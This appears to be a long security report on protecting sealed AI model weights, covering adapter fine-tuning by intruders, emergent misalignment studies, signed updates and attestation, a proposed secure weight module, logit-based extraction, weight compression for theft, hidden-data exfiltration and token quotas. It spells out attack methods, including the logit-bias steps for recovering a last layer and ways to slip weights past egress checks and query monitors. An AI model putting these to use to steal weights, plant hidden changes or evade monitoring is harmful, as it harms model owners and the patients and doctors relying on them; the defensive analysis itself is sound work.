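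OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. OpenAI's notice gives no reason. Microsoft will continue to offer fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 until at least April 2027, and Google sells a similar service for its Gemini models.

### Adapters

Microsoft's service uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter to use with them. *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, an article about a service from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a LoRA adapter as two small matrices that modify the model's weights during inference.

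A matrix is a grid of numbers, and a language model's weights consist mostly of large ones. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million numbers, and ordinary training could adjust each of them separately. LoRA adds a change that is the product of two thin matrices:

new weights = W + B × A

Here W is the original grid, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is a full-size grid, so every number in W can change. But training has to find only the numbers in B and A:

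4,096 × 16 + 16 × 4,096 = 131,072

That is 0.8 percent of 16.8 million. The 16 is called the rank. At rank 1, B would be a single column and A a single row, and each entry in the change would be a number from B times a number from A. Every row of the change would then be a multiple of A. Rank 16 adds together 16 changes of this kind. This allows much less freedom than ordinary training, but it's usually enough to change a model's manner or sharpen an existing skill. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* says that customers can choose the adapter's size, and that larger adapters can learn more complex tasks but need more data.

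At the same proportion, an adapter for a model with a trillion weights would have about 8 billion numbers, or 8 gigabytes at one byte each, compared with a terabyte for the model. It would be easy to steal but useless by itself, because it contains only changes to weights the thief doesn't have. Thinking Machines' *Downloading Weights* explains how customers can download their adapters, which makes sense because the models these customers train are public.

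More importantly for a sealed model, the original weights W stay the same, so someone who checked only those weights after an attack would find nothing wrong.

### What an intruder gains by ordering training

An intruder might want to fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards. Gekker and colleagues point to research showing that relatively few examples can do this while leaving a model's abilities intact, and they give this as a reason to keep the weights from thieves. But if sealed hardware trains on request, an intruder can do it without stealing the weights, although the resulting model will run only on that hardware. Classifiers inside the enclave would still screen its answers, because they are separate programs that the training doesn't change.

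Training can also specialize the model for the intruder's own task. This is probably the smallest gain, since a leading model can already do most things when asked, but it does save tokens. Microsoft's customers fine-tune partly to shorten their prompts, because the model no longer needs the same instructions and examples every time. Shorter prompts would also let an intruder get more done under a token cap.

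A hidden change to the model the doctors use could do the hospital the most harm. End-to-end encryption doesn't protect against this, because the enclave itself produces the bad answer, encrypts it correctly and sends it to the doctor. The altered model might favor one company's drug, or leave a weakness in software it writes for the hospital, and otherwise behave normally. Routine tests would probably miss a change that affects its answers in only a few situations.

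### How far a narrow change spreads

An intruder may also change more than intended. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. It gave such harmful answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 that the team had fixed in advance. When the team presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the wider change disappeared.

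The 2026 paper tests an explanation on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a downloadable model with 14 billion weights. Narrow training on harmful examples produced broad misbehavior at a rate of 27.7 percent. The researchers had identified a small set of patterns in the model's internal activity that existed before this training and that they associate with taking on a persona. When they removed those patterns throughout training, the rate fell to zero. Adding the patterns to a model that had received no harmful training raised its rate to as much as 45.4 percent. Removing them from the training updates, rather than from the model's activity, left the rate at 26.6 percent, which counts against the idea that the broad misbehavior is just a side effect of how training adjusts weights.

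*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes the persona explanation. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, models gave more harmful answers to questions that were closer to their training examples in the original model's representations. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. The researchers found no single harmful direction that carried over from one fine-tuned model to another. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the harm varies across questions.

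The disagreement matters for testing. If Li and colleagues are right, the most revealing questions are those close to whatever the intruder trained the model on. The hospital doesn't know what that was, so a standard list of questions could give a falsely reassuring result. But a medical model that gave alarming answers 6 percent of the time, let alone 28, would soon get complaints. The hospital is therefore likely to notice careless training, and should worry more about an intruder who tests the altered model before leaving.

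In the security course experiment, nearly identical text had very different effects depending on the purpose it implied. A scan of training files for forbidden content could easily miss that purpose.

### Fixed weights, signed updates or approved training

The strictest defense is a device that can only run the model. Gekker and colleagues propose that their secure weight module keep the weights in a write-once store, separate from the memory that holds prompts and answers. An intruder on the host would have no training command to send and nowhere to put altered weights. The device must also reject adapters from the host, since an intruder could use one to change the model's behavior without altering the stored weights.

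How practical it is to update the weights depends on whether the owner can erase the store, which the proposal doesn't specify. If not, every new version needs a new module, and a developer with 500 devices and weekly updates would replace 26,000 modules a year. Replacing modules might be practical for a model that rarely changes. OpenAI, for example, will retire GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date of that version. But developers fix faults and adjust safeguards far more often than they replace whole models. If the owner can erase and refill the store, updating a terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. In that case, the device needs a way to determine whose new weights to accept.

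The vendor can settle that by training the model on its own premises and signing a digest of each new set of weights or each adapter. The sealed hardware holds the vendor's public key and rejects anything without a valid signature. An intruder on the hospital's host can't make such a signature, so the hardware would reject a bad adapter the intruder had trained elsewhere.

The intruder could still supply an old file whose signature remains valid, perhaps a version with a known weakness. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers could similarly bring back a retired, vulnerable enclave program that still has permission to decrypt the weights. The hardware can prevent this with a version counter that only goes up. The host can also withhold updates, which the vendor would notice only if the device had to report its version.

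Signed updates suit a developer who updates often, because signing takes moments and an 8-gigabyte adapter arrives in seconds. Much of the risk moves to the vendor's signing service, where an intruder could get a bad adapter signed, as Adobe's intruders did with their malware. The hospital, however, can't adapt the model to its own patients unless it sends their records to the vendor, and it bought a sealed model to avoid doing that.

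Training inside the enclave would keep the records in the hospital. The staff would encrypt their examples for the enclave, which would train an adapter and never release that adapter unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention training inside a TEE as an option but leave its design to others, and Gekker and colleagues list confidential fine-tuning as a project that people could still develop. Because the compromised host passes on the training orders, the enclave would also have to require a quorum of people to sign a digest of the exact training file on their own devices.

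This would stop an intruder who controls only the host, but not one who gets a bad file past the approvers. Bybit's signers, for example, approved a request they misunderstood. Reading 1,000 examples at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours, so three approvers would spend 25 hours on every update. A developer who updates weekly would be tempted to let AI agents do the reading. Gekker and colleagues caution that agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, which makes them a weaker safeguard than separate people. Approving the finished adapter on its test results, as suggested earlier, would probably be more useful than reading the examples more closely.

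For most vendors, signed updates are the most practical choice. Training inside the seal is worthwhile mainly when a customer has to use data that can't leave the building. Permanently fixed weights make sense for a model so dangerous that an unauthorized change would be worse than a slow update.

### Finding a change after the intruder has gone

Shutting an intruder out stops new commands, but an adapter trained the week before is still in storage, and the enclave will load it at the next restart. Microsoft's service also keeps the three most recent versions from each training job, and customers can copy them to other subscriptions and train and deploy the copies independently there. Foundry removes a deployment that receives no requests for 15 days, but it keeps the model, so someone can deploy it again. A model that doctors use every day would not reach that limit. If the staff use the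 altered model as the starting point for further training, the next version may inherit the change.

Gekker and colleagues suggest that AI providers respond to such incidents by freezing fine-tuning and restoring a saved version they know is safe. The owner is in a better position than after distillation because the altered model is still on their hardware and they can delete it. But someone first has to notice the change and identify the last version saved before it. If the intruder arrived six weeks before discovery and the model changes weekly, about six versions are suspect.

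If an intruder substituted another adapter, ordinary attestation wouldn't reveal the change. The generic loader in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design can run many different models, so the loader would still be genuine and pass the check.

The loader can close this gap by computing a digest of the weights and of every adapter after decrypting them, then including those digests in the attestation. The attestation already carries a temporary public key, so adding a few more values should not be difficult. A doctor's device would compare them with a list signed by the vendor. After an intruder had replaced the adapter, the comparison might look like this, with each digest cut to its first four characters:

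| Part | Expected digest | Reported digest |
|---|---|---|
| Loader program | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Original weights | 40b9 | 40b9 |
| Adapter | d25a | 91f3 |

Changing even one number in the adapter would change its digest. An extra adapter would add a fourth line that isn't on the vendor's list. The doctors' devices or the vendor must make the comparison, because a compromised host could falsely report a match.

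At two gigabytes a second, computing the digests would take about eight minutes for a terabyte of weights and four seconds for the adapter. That is acceptable at startup, when attestation normally happens. But an intruder who replaced the adapter later would go undetected until the next restart. The loader must therefore refuse new adapters while it is running, or issue a new attestation whenever it accepts one.

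An adapter trained inside the hospital's enclave won't be on the vendor's list. The approvers could sign its digest after seeing its test results, and the doctors' devices could accept only adapters with those signatures. But every digest would still match if the approvers had let the intruder's examples through. The enclave should also keep a signed record of each adapter's training file, starting version and approvers, so that investigators who later find a bad file can trace every version that came from it.

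## The secure weight module: an interface meant to reveal little

The enclaves described so far run on ordinary processors. According to Gekker and colleagues, even the most advanced of them depend on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromises any one may be able to read the weights. Their proposed secure weight module would replace these components with a single device. This would make the weights much harder to steal, but the device would still respond to requests from a compromised host.

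### A chip that can only run a model

The module would hold an AI accelerator, in effect a full graphics chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It would have no operating system, no drivers and no general-purpose instructions. Its circuits would perform only the operations that inference needs, so an intruder would have no command to copy out the weights.

The weights would stay in the write-once store, which also rules out fine-tuning. Fixed pathways would keep the weights from leaking into the separate memory for prompts, intermediate results and answers. An independent monitor would check that the chip carried out only valid operations and raise a fault otherwise. The host would have only a minimal interface for sending prompts and receiving answers.

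Gekker and colleagues hope the design is simple enough to allow formal verification, a mathematical proof that the hardware behaves as specified. Such a proof is probably impractical for commodity processors with billions of transistors.

Building the device would be much harder than building an HSM, because an HSM's cryptographic circuits are fairly simple. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against a well-funded state would take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production. It should reduce performance by less than about 10 percent, though that estimate may be optimistic. Oesch and colleagues cite neural network circuits that split every sensitive value into random shares, so that measuring the chip's power use reveals less. Splitting the values increased a combined measure of circuit size and delay about fivefold. They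 also warn that an attacker who deliberately sets off a tamper alarm may be able to shut down a heart monitor at a critical moment. An attacker might disable the module in the same way if it erases its weights when it detects tampering.

*Tessera* (2026) is a small-scale precedent for part of the design. It protects models on devices such as vehicles and medical equipment by decrypting the weights directly into memory on the accelerator chip, just before the chip uses them. *Tessera* also reports reading every weight of three small unprotected models on an NVIDIA Jetson board through an ordinary system file, without exploiting a flaw.

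### Why an answer gives away more than a signature

An HSM's casing protects the key from physical theft, but mathematics protects it from the device's own output. Cryptographers judge a signature scheme by a game:

1. The attacker receives the public key.
2. The attacker chooses messages and gets a valid signature on each.
3. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on any new message.

A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning, assuming a certain mathematical problem is as hard as experts believe. Adobe's intruders had the access described in step 2. Because the scheme was secure, they could not keep signing after Adobe shut the service down.

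In the equivalent game for a language model, the attacker chooses prompts, collects the answers, and wins by answering a new prompt well without the model. A student model does this after distillation. The attacker needs no flaw in the interface, because answers to old questions help with new ones whenever the questions have something in common. Models can learn from training data for the same reason. Cryptographers design signatures so that old ones don't help anyone forge new ones, but a model would be useless if its answers followed no learnable pattern.

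The attacker can also succeed partially. A copy of the model that solves 80 percent as many problems as the original may still be worth having, whereas a forged signature either passes the check or fails.

Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that while decades of research made HSM operations provably safe, "no equivalent body of work yet exists for AI ...". They call limiting distillation a prerequisite for realizing the module's full potential, and an open problem for many uses. Their proposed research project would look for an interface that prevents extraction or, failing that, keeps the rate of leakage acceptably low. For a general-purpose model, only limiting the leakage looks realistic.

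### What text, top scores and full logits disclose

How much an attacker learns depends on the form of the answer. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several forms on a Qwen model with 600 million weights. Training on school mathematics raised the model's score from 4.0 to 44.6 percent. Student models that started from the original Qwen model were then trained to reproduce the new skill, some on the trained model's scores for the next token at points within the problems, and others on the text of 2,000 worked answers. A second experiment did much the same for coding.

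| What the student saw | Share of mathematics gain recovered | Share of coding gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores only | 12% | 46% |
| Scores for every token | 56% | 44% |
| Text of full answers | 96% | 100% |

Text did best, even though logits contain more information per token, because it showed whole solutions from start to finish. The logits covered only what the teacher might write next at points in the problem. An attacker who can request logits, add a token and request logits again also gets the solutions.

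The experiment favoured the attacker, because teacher and student had the same design and starting weights. Even so, it suggests that hiding the scores does little to protect a skill the model demonstrates in its text.

### How logits gave away a layer

Full logits also let an attacker calculate some of the weights without training a student model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to several OpenAI models, with the company's permission, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

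A language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of the list is the hidden dimension. The last layer, a matrix W, turns the hidden state into one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W × hidden state

In the smallest LLaMA model, 4,096 numbers determine 32,000 logits, so the logits cannot vary freely. For example, in a toy model with a hidden dimension of 2 and a vocabulary of four words, W turns a hidden state (a, b) into the logits a, b, a + b and 2a − b.

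| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| Second | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| Third | 4, 3 | 4, 3, 7, 5 |

The third set of logits is the sum of the first two. Every later set will also be some mixture of them, such as twice the first minus the second, because all the logits lie in a subspace whose dimension is at most the hidden dimension. An attacker therefore keeps sending prompts until new replies are only mixtures of old ones, then counts the independent replies, which number 2 in this example.

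Computers round their numbers, so real replies are never exact mixtures. The attacker instead puts the replies in a large matrix and computes its singular values, which measure how much the replies vary in each independent direction. The values drop sharply after the last real direction. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop came within one place of that number. For GPT-2 Small, the result was 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

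The same replies reveal W, the model's last layer, except for an unknown change of coordinates. Written side by side as columns, the toy model's first two replies form a 4-by-2 matrix that equals W multiplied by a 2-by-2 matrix of the secret hidden states. No number of prompts can completely remove the uncertainty, because rotating the hidden states and rotating W to compensate would leave every logit the same.

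OpenAI's public service did not return full logits. It gave the logarithms of the probabilities of the top five tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Carlini and colleagues combined the two features:

1. They chose a prompt and used its most likely token as a reference.
2. They added the same large bias to four other tokens, which pushed them into the top five.
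3. They compared each of the four with the reference and corrected for the bias, which gave the differences between the original logits.
4. They repeated this with another four tokens until they had covered the vocabulary.

With a 100,000-token vocabulary, each prompt takes 25,000 queries, but the queries were very short. Recovering the last layer of OpenAI's ada model, which has a hidden dimension of 1,024, took fewer than 20 million queries and cost about $4. Finding the hidden dimension of two GPT-3.5 models cost $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed the results. The team estimated that recovering those models' last layers would have cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it. If an enclave returned every logit, an intruder on its host could do without the logit bias and would need only a few thousand replies.

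The last layer is a small part of a model. In the smallest LLaMA model, it has 131 million weights, about 2 percent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to reach the layer below. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) offers a reason why the layer below is hard to reach. In a toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a matrix below the last layer could change without affecting any output, so no query could reveal them. The proportion may be different in a real model. However, a thief doesn't need the original values of those weights if a copy with different ones gives the same answers.

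### What providers changed, and what theory adds

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the probabilities it returned, and Google also changed its service. Hiding the probabilities altogether would not have been enough, because an attacker can raise one token's bias until that token becomes the answer. The bias required shows how far the token's logit was below the highest logit. The best attack of this kind needs 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25, so it is about 15 times slower but still practical.

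Removing the bias setting would stop both attacks, but some customers use it to restrict a model to permitted words. A list of forbidden tokens could safely serve part of that purpose. OpenAI could correct its service with a software update, but the makers of a secure weight module would need to settle such details early because an interface built into hardware is much harder to change.

Researchers have since examined whether logits could reveal more than one layer. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built matrices of logits with a row for each prompt and columns for possible continuations. In a wide range of open models, a few rows nearly determined the rest. They could therefore approximate a model's reply to one prompt by combining its logits on unrelated prompts, even nonsensical ones.

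Golowich, Liu and Shetty then proved in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) that an algorithm can efficiently learn any model with enough of this structure by requesting its logits. Learning such models from their text alone is probably intractable in the worst case. An interface that returns only text therefore rules out this method, though the Qwen results show that worst-case difficulty is little evidence of how hard an ordinary skill is to learn.

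The theorem does not yet threaten large models. It requires the approximation error to fall quickly as the number of independent rows, called the rank, increases. In the model tested, the error fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving it would take about a thousand times the rank. A simplified version of the algorithm did learn to imitate a tiny story-writing model. Its sentences were readable but did not always make sense, as in one where a baby bear "soundly looked down the newspaper".

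### Four ways to restrict the answers

Gekker and colleagues suggest returning fewer probabilities, adding noise, withholding the model's reasoning, and monitoring queries for signs of extraction.

**Fewer probabilities.** This restriction has a mathematical guarantee. Suppose, as before, that the model gives "food" a probability of 0.6, "water" 0.3 and "milk" 0.1, and that the module returns raw logits for the top two words. The attacker learns that "food" is twice as likely as "water", and that "milk" is no likelier than "water". If there are no other words, the probability of "milk" could be anything from 0 to 0.25. With 150,000 hidden words, their combined probability could be almost anything. Nie and colleagues give the exact size of this uncertainty:

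uncertainty = hidden tokens × e^(lowest visible logit) ÷ (sum of e^(logit) over visible tokens + hidden tokens × e^(lowest visible logit))

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average uncertainty for the Qwen model was 0.91 when the top 20 logits were visible and 0.81 when the top 100 were visible. If the interface returns probabilities instead of raw logits, the attacker knows how much probability is missing, and the average uncertainty with the top 20 tokens visible drops to 0.18.

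The guarantee applies to one position in a text at a time, so it does not cover an attacker who combines many positions or collects whole answers. Doctors would still see everything they normally do, but hospital software could no longer use the probabilities to estimate the model's confidence.

Adding random noise to the logits would not conceal the hidden dimension very well. Khilar recovered it from a toy model even when the noise was as large as the logits, although errors in the recovered last layer grew in proportion to the noise. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) instead proposes changes to the logits designed to defeat the count of independent replies. Such changes also require evidence that the model remains useful, since changing the logits can change which word the model writes. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions look like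 1,024 by adding false ones with very little influence on the output.

Noise is a weaker defence against copying the model's behaviour. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves that when a server randomizes its answers, one strategy for copying simple classifiers needs only a logarithmic factor more queries. A language model is far more complicated, but the attacker's basic remedy is still to ask more questions and average out the errors.

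Differential privacy, one of the techniques that Gekker and colleagues mention, adds enough noise to guarantee that a result would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. To hide a whole model this way, the answers would have to be almost the same whichever weights the module held, which would make them useless. The technique could protect a single patient's record in the training data, but it couldn't keep someone from copying the model's skill at medicine.

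**Hidden reasoning.** *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) constructs tasks in which a learner who sees only final answers needs many more examples than one who sees every step, and the gap grows with the number of steps. This is a theoretical reason to expect some protection from hiding a model's reasoning, but no guarantee of it for the tasks people give language models.

Attackers can write the missing reasoning themselves. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) trained models to reconstruct detailed reasoning from a question, its answer and, where available, a summary. Student models learned more from these reconstructions than from the answers and summaries alone. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expanded the summaries that commercial models provide and trained students on the result. After a further round of trial-and-error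 training, those students did about as well as students trained on the real reasoning. The extra training takes computing power, so hiding the reasoning may still hinder an attacker with little hardware, but it would also hinder doctors who check a diagnosis against the reasoning.

**Query monitoring.** Some detectors, including several cited by *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), score how difficult queries are or how closely they resemble one another. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can often evade such defences. They also consider limiting how many biased queries anyone could make about one prompt. To stop attackers from splitting the work between accounts, a provider would have to pool every customer's queries, which creates a privacy risk.

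Monitoring cannot offer a general guarantee, because an intruder can send the same questions as a doctor. A secure weight module would also have to keep a history of patients' questions inside the device to look for patterns. A filter that looks for forbidden subjects could miss the nonsensical prompts that Golowich and colleagues used. Their method needs logits, however, so a text-only interface would make such a filter harder to bypass.

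Of the four restrictions, returning only text, with no bias setting, is the easiest to justify. It blocks the known methods of calculating the last layer and takes little away from most users. The other three can make copying slower or more expensive, but nobody has shown by how much for a large language model.

### Whether to build it

The best argument for the module is that stolen weights are worth far more than collected answers, which can train only a partial copy. Limiting the volume of answers is also pointless if an attacker can take the weights another way. Gekker and colleagues add that the module could allow AI to be used in national security settings where a TEE is not secure enough, and could help countries verify agreements about how they use their models.

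The module, however, would not have stopped any of the intruders or distillers in the public cases described earlier. They used stolen credentials or fraudulent accounts, and the module would have processed their prompts like any others. Spending money to control who may send requests would have done more to stop them. Public cases are an incomplete guide, since a state that stole weights would try to hide the theft, but they show how losses are happening now.

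The experts behind *AI Security Priorities* were also doubtful about value for money. They gave the module 35.54 for importance, on a scale from −10 to 100, but only 0.03 for cost-effectiveness. Methods for auditing AI companies scored 36.83 and 1.74, so the experts considered them about equally important and nearly 60 times as cost-effective. The second score comes from a formula:

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing projects + 1))

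Such a formula nearly always ranks a modest project above a new chip. A library of security documents came first, with an importance of only 8.75, and confidential computing scored even lower than the module. The numbers also come from small groups. The workshop that rated importance had 14 people, and seven people rated effort. Irregular, which helped run the study, sells security audits and disclosed the conflict of interest. The ranking is reasonable evidence that work that takes less effort should come first, but not that the module is a bad idea.

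Timing is a more serious problem. The proposed accelerator would run only transformers, the design behind today's language models. Building it would take years, and if developers move to a different design in that time, the chip may be unable to run the models that most need protection.

The module therefore best suits a developer whose models would be dangerous in the hands of a foreign state, and who can wait for the chip to be built. A hospital would gain more from better control over who can use the model it already has. Work on the interface can begin before the chip exists, because vendors can already restrict what an enclave returns.

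## Egress limits and token quotas: bounding how much an intruder can take

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also adopted stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Most of the security controls, such as requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights, were standard practice at careful companies. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* also announced a more unusual measure, "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which cap how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights.

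The egress cap makes the size of the weights an advantage for the defender. A very large file takes a long time to leave through a narrow connection, and the unusual traffic may set off an alarm before the thief has all of it. Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker deep inside its systems would struggle to finish in time. The full report, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), calls the control experimental and describes it as a step towards networks with no outside connection, should those become necessary. A more ordinary benefit was that staff had to find out what data was leaving their systems and why.

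Anthropic listed egress limits first among ten notable controls in its February 2026 risk report, and the August report lists them again, according to ai.rud.is. But in August Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so outsiders can't tell whether the egress limits have known gaps. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), it plans to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". Those environments will still have to send answers out to users.

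### Five gigabytes a day

The 1.28 billion tokens a day estimated earlier for one captured server come to about 5 gigabytes, at about four bytes a token. If the owner capped the server's outgoing data at that rate, a thief would need about 195 days to send out a one-terabyte weight file, even after blocking every real answer to make room for it. The cap would never delay an answer, because the server can't generate text any faster.

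The table compares the weight file with what an intruder might take by using the model. The figures for the two datasets are calculated at 2,000 tokens per exchange.

| What leaves the server | Size | Share of a 1 TB weight file |
|---|---|---|
| One overnight conversation | 5.8 MB | 0.0006% |
| A dataset the size of DeepSeek's by February 2026 | 1.2 GB | 0.12% |
| A dataset the size of MiniMax's by February 2026 | 104 GB | 10% |
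| The weights | 1,000 GB | 100% |

An intruder on the host can't read a sealed model's weights, so an egress limit matters only if the seal fails, perhaps through a flaw in the enclave. The limit is still worth having, because without one the intruder could then send out a terabyte over a fast connection in minutes.

### Smaller files and hidden data

A thief can compress the weights before sending them. Companies already compress models two- to fourfold, but they need the compressed version to run quickly, while a thief can accept a file that takes a lot of computation to repair before it works. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) took advantage of this difference in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They divided each layer's weights into small groups, replaced each group with the nearest entry in a codebook of typical groups, and repeated the process on the remaining errors.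 To repair the model, they unpacked the weights and trained it on a billion tokens.

Researchers compressed a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, and it lost only 1.6 percent of its accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam. They call the compression 16-fold, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. Repairing the model after compression took about 0.01 percent as many tokens as its original training. The same repair applied to random weights produced a model that scored no better than chance, so the ability must have come from the compressed file.

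Brown and colleagues think attackers could compress model weights 100-fold, and they suggest 160-fold for a Llama model with 70 billion weights. For the Llama model, they measured how much the compressed weights differed from the originals, but not how well the compressed model worked. The 16-fold result is much better supported, but it comes from a model far smaller than those a thief would most want. Larger models may compress better, judging by the errors in their compressed weights.

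Brown and colleagues also estimate how long a theft would take. For a single server, their formula amounts to:

days = size of weights ÷ (compression × output per day × share of output that can hide data)

The last term accounts for the thief having to disguise the weights as ordinary answers, since the owner may inspect outgoing traffic. Assuming the owner has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^days. If p is 1 percent, a thief who needs 195 days succeeds 14 percent of the time. Compressing the file 16-fold shortens the theft to 12 days and raises the chance of success to 88 percent.

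The owner can reduce the share of output that can hide data. A model chooses each token using random numbers generated from a starting value, called a seed. In the method from Rinberg and colleagues, the owner logs the seed so that a separate trusted server can run the same model over a sample of finished answers and check whether each token is the one the model should have chosen. Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the server can check all the tokens in one pass instead of producing them one at a time.

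The check can't be exact, because computers round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. For about 2 percent of tokens in these experiments, an uncompromised server could also have produced a different token. A thief can hide a small amount of data in those choices. With a Qwen model of 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues limited the hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of what the traffic could otherwise carry, which would slow a thief more than 200-fold.

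The next table applies both results to the captured server. It assumes a thief could fill all the unchecked output with weights, which favors the thief.

| Compression | Time if nobody checks the output | Time if the owner checks it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 195 days | 107 years |
| 16-fold | 12 days | 6.7 years |
| 100-fold | 2 days | 13 months |

A large provider is more exposed. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a data centre that sends out a terabyte a day, about as much as 195 such servers. Checking increases the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from one day to more than 200, but 16-fold compression reduces it to about 13. They also describe an extreme case in which 10,000 compromised servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can react.

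The paper's bound holds only if the checking server is honest, the thief cannot predict which answers it will check, and no data escapes by other routes, such as the timing of replies. The false alarm rate is also unclear, because the paper gives it as below 1 percent in one place and as 0.01 percent in another. If the rate applies to single tokens, 50 million tokens a day could produce just under 500,000 false alarms at the first rate or 5,000 at the second. The owner would then have to judge whole answers or longer periods instead of reacting to each token.

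In October 2026, Anthropic reported a similar prototype that runs on its production service and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. It also began signing all its internal token traffic, which has so far exposed one harmless glitch. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the original purpose was to catch attackers who secretly modify a model after training. Anthropic hasn't given a figure for how much hidden data could get past the prototype.

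These checks don't restrict an intruder who only uses the model. An exploit or training example that the real model wrote will pass, because it matches the model's expected output.

### What a quota allows

To limit use, the owner has to cap the answers themselves. A common method is the token bucket, which engineers also use to control network traffic. The bucket holds an allowance of tokens. It refills at a steady rate r until it reaches a maximum b, called the burst allowance, and each answer uses up as many tokens as it contains. When the bucket is empty, requests have to wait. Over any period T, the model can therefore produce at most:

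b + rT tokens

A token bucket with capacity b and refill rate r lets an intruder take at most b + rT in any period of length T, because it holds at most b at the start and gains at most rT during the period. A plain daily counter is a looser limit, since an intruder could use one day's quota just before midnight and the next day's just after.

Suppose a hospital has a quota of 50 million tokens a day, with a negligible burst allowance. That is enough for 25,000 exchanges and uses about 4 percent of the server's capacity. An intruder who took the whole quota would need 6 days to collect a dataset the size of DeepSeek's, 136 days for Moonshot's and 520 days for MiniMax's. Without the quota, the same server could produce a dataset the size of MiniMax's in 20 days. If the hospital found the intruder after two weeks, the intruder would have taken at most 700 million tokens, less than 3 percent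 of MiniMax's total.

But a useful dataset can be much smaller than MiniMax's. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack as one that collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and makes the student model better at high-risk work such as coding, hacking or biology. Under the hospital's quota, collecting 10,000 transcripts of 2,000 tokens each would take less than ten hours. Collecting the same number of transcripts of long software tasks, at 100,000 tokens each, would take 20 days. The quota therefore protects the model's skill at long tasks better than at short ones.

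The daily quota gives almost no protection against a single targeted request. The overnight conversation in the first table uses 1.44 million tokens, which is 3 percent of one day's allowance. To stop the conversation from finishing in eight hours, the hospital would have to cut the quota below 4.3 million tokens a day, even with no burst allowance. A hospital with 1,000 doctors would then have about two exchanges per doctor per day.

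The burst allowance also matters more for short intrusions. Doctors don't ask questions at a steady rate, so a realistic bucket might hold 10 million tokens for the morning rush. An intruder who found it full could take all 10 million within minutes. Over two weeks, that burst would add only 1.4 percent to the total tokens taken.

The quota has to count every token the model generates, including reasoning hidden from users. Otherwise, an intruder could have the model do most of the work in tokens that aren't counted. Input tokens need a limit too, since they can far outnumber output tokens.

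### A counter that the host can't reset

The program inside the enclave has to keep the token count, because an intruder could change a count kept by the host. Attestation can prove that the program enforces the quota. But the enclave loses its memory whenever it restarts. If it started with a full bucket each time, an intruder could restart it whenever the allowance ran out. With a 10-million-token bucket and 20 minutes to reload the model, repeated restarts would yield roughly 450 million tokens a day, nine times the quota.

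The enclave could save its token count in an encrypted file on the host's disk. The intruder couldn't read or edit the file but could replace it with an older copy that has a lower count. The protected hardware therefore needs a small permanent counter that only goes up. Such counters tend to be slow and to wear out with use, so the enclave shouldn't update one for every token. It can reserve 100,000 tokens at a time and record the reservation before generating any of them. The hospital's quota would then take 500 updates a day, and a crash would waste at most the unused part of one reservation.

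Refilling the bucket also requires a clock. If the enclave gets the time from the host, an intruder can refill an empty bucket by moving the clock forward. The enclave needs either a clock inside the protected hardware or a signed time from a server that the intruder doesn't control.

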